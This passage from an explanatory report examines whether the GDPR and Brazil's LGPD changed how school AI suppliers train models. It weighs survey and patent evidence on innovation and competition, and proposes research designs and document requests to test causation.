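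Schools also have good reasons unrelated to privacy for buying products built on language models. One model can do many tasks, and the school does not have to build anything. A move from specially trained models to language models after 2022 is therefore weak evidence that data protection law caused the change.

### Safer methods or fewer projects?

Supporters of strict rules argue that such rules push developers towards safer methods and better organised data. The patent study partly supports this, as do Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022), who found that the GDPR led German firms to innovate more, although the innovations were less radical. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large US financial companies in which those with more European business invested more in machine learning. Compliance may have forced these companies to organise their data, which AI also requires. But the study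 covered only eleven companies, all with far more money and legal expertise than a school supplier.

Critics argue that the rules mostly stop useful work. In every annual survey since 2020 by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, between 56 and 100 per cent of companies have said that the GDPR caused innovation projects to fail or never start. Figures that high probably depend on how Bitkom asked the question, and its members would benefit from looser rules. The research institute ZEW found a smaller effect in 2024, when 24 per cent of German firms in the information economy said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13 per cent in 2020.

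Research on medicine shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises a study which found that drug companies that had relied more on European trial sites started fewer clinical trials after the GDPR and enrolled fewer patients. One Scandinavian research group reported spending more time on compliance than on research. In Finland, however, a study found that a stricter national law harmed research using medical registries, while the GDPR did not. The same could be true for schools, because much of their authority to share records also comes from national law.

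The critics' point about competition is especially relevant to education. Frey and colleagues found that the GDPR seems to have strengthened established companies in AI patenting, and Demirer and colleagues found smaller cost increases for large firms. A tutoring company that already holds millions of student answers has an advantage over a new company that must ask each school for records. Federated learning could in principle reduce that advantage by letting schools train the new company's model without handing over their files. But the new company would still have to persuade fifty schools to install its software, while the established company already has customers.

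There is more evidence that the GDPR discourages some projects than that it leads developers to train models more privately. *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026), from the Brussels think tank the Lisbon Council, argues that widespread use of such technologies was central to the regulation's original vision, and that "ambition and reality have diverged". Martin and von Grafenstein report that companies have struggled to sell tools for analysing protected data, other than those for synthetic data. None of this evidence shows how many school projects stopped or whether they would have helped pupils.

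The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin wants lawmakers to loosen the rules on collecting and sharing data, but von Grafenstein thinks the law already gives researchers a lot of freedom, and blames legal uncertainty and very cautious institutions. Von Grafenstein's explanation fits schools better because the GDPR's rules on consent and research are looser than many writers on education assume. If schools refuse to share data because they misunderstand the law, clear guidance and model contracts would help them more than new training software.

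### What would show that the law was the cause?

Researchers would need to compare how developers trained their models before and after a legal change, and do the same for similar developers whom the change did not affect. Suppose the share of European school suppliers that pool records falls from 90 to 70 per cent, while the share among American suppliers falls from 90 to 80. The law might then explain 10 points of the 20-point European fall, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, because American suppliers have also had new privacy rules, and language models may have spread at different speeds in the two regions.

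Brazil offers a better comparison because projects for younger and older pupils there have the same regulator and much the same technology. Until the ANPD's statement of May 2023, developers could read the LGPD as requiring parental consent for children under 12, but not for adolescents. If fear of that rule had kept developers from pooling records, projects with primary pupils should have moved towards pooling after the statement more than projects with older pupils did.

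There may be too few projects for such a comparison to detect anything, in which case documents would be more useful than statistics. An impact assessment or a public tender can show that an authority planned to train centrally, received legal advice against it and chose another method. Researchers could request these documents under freedom-of-information laws. Their requests should also cover cancelled projects, because a count of the methods in use would miss them.
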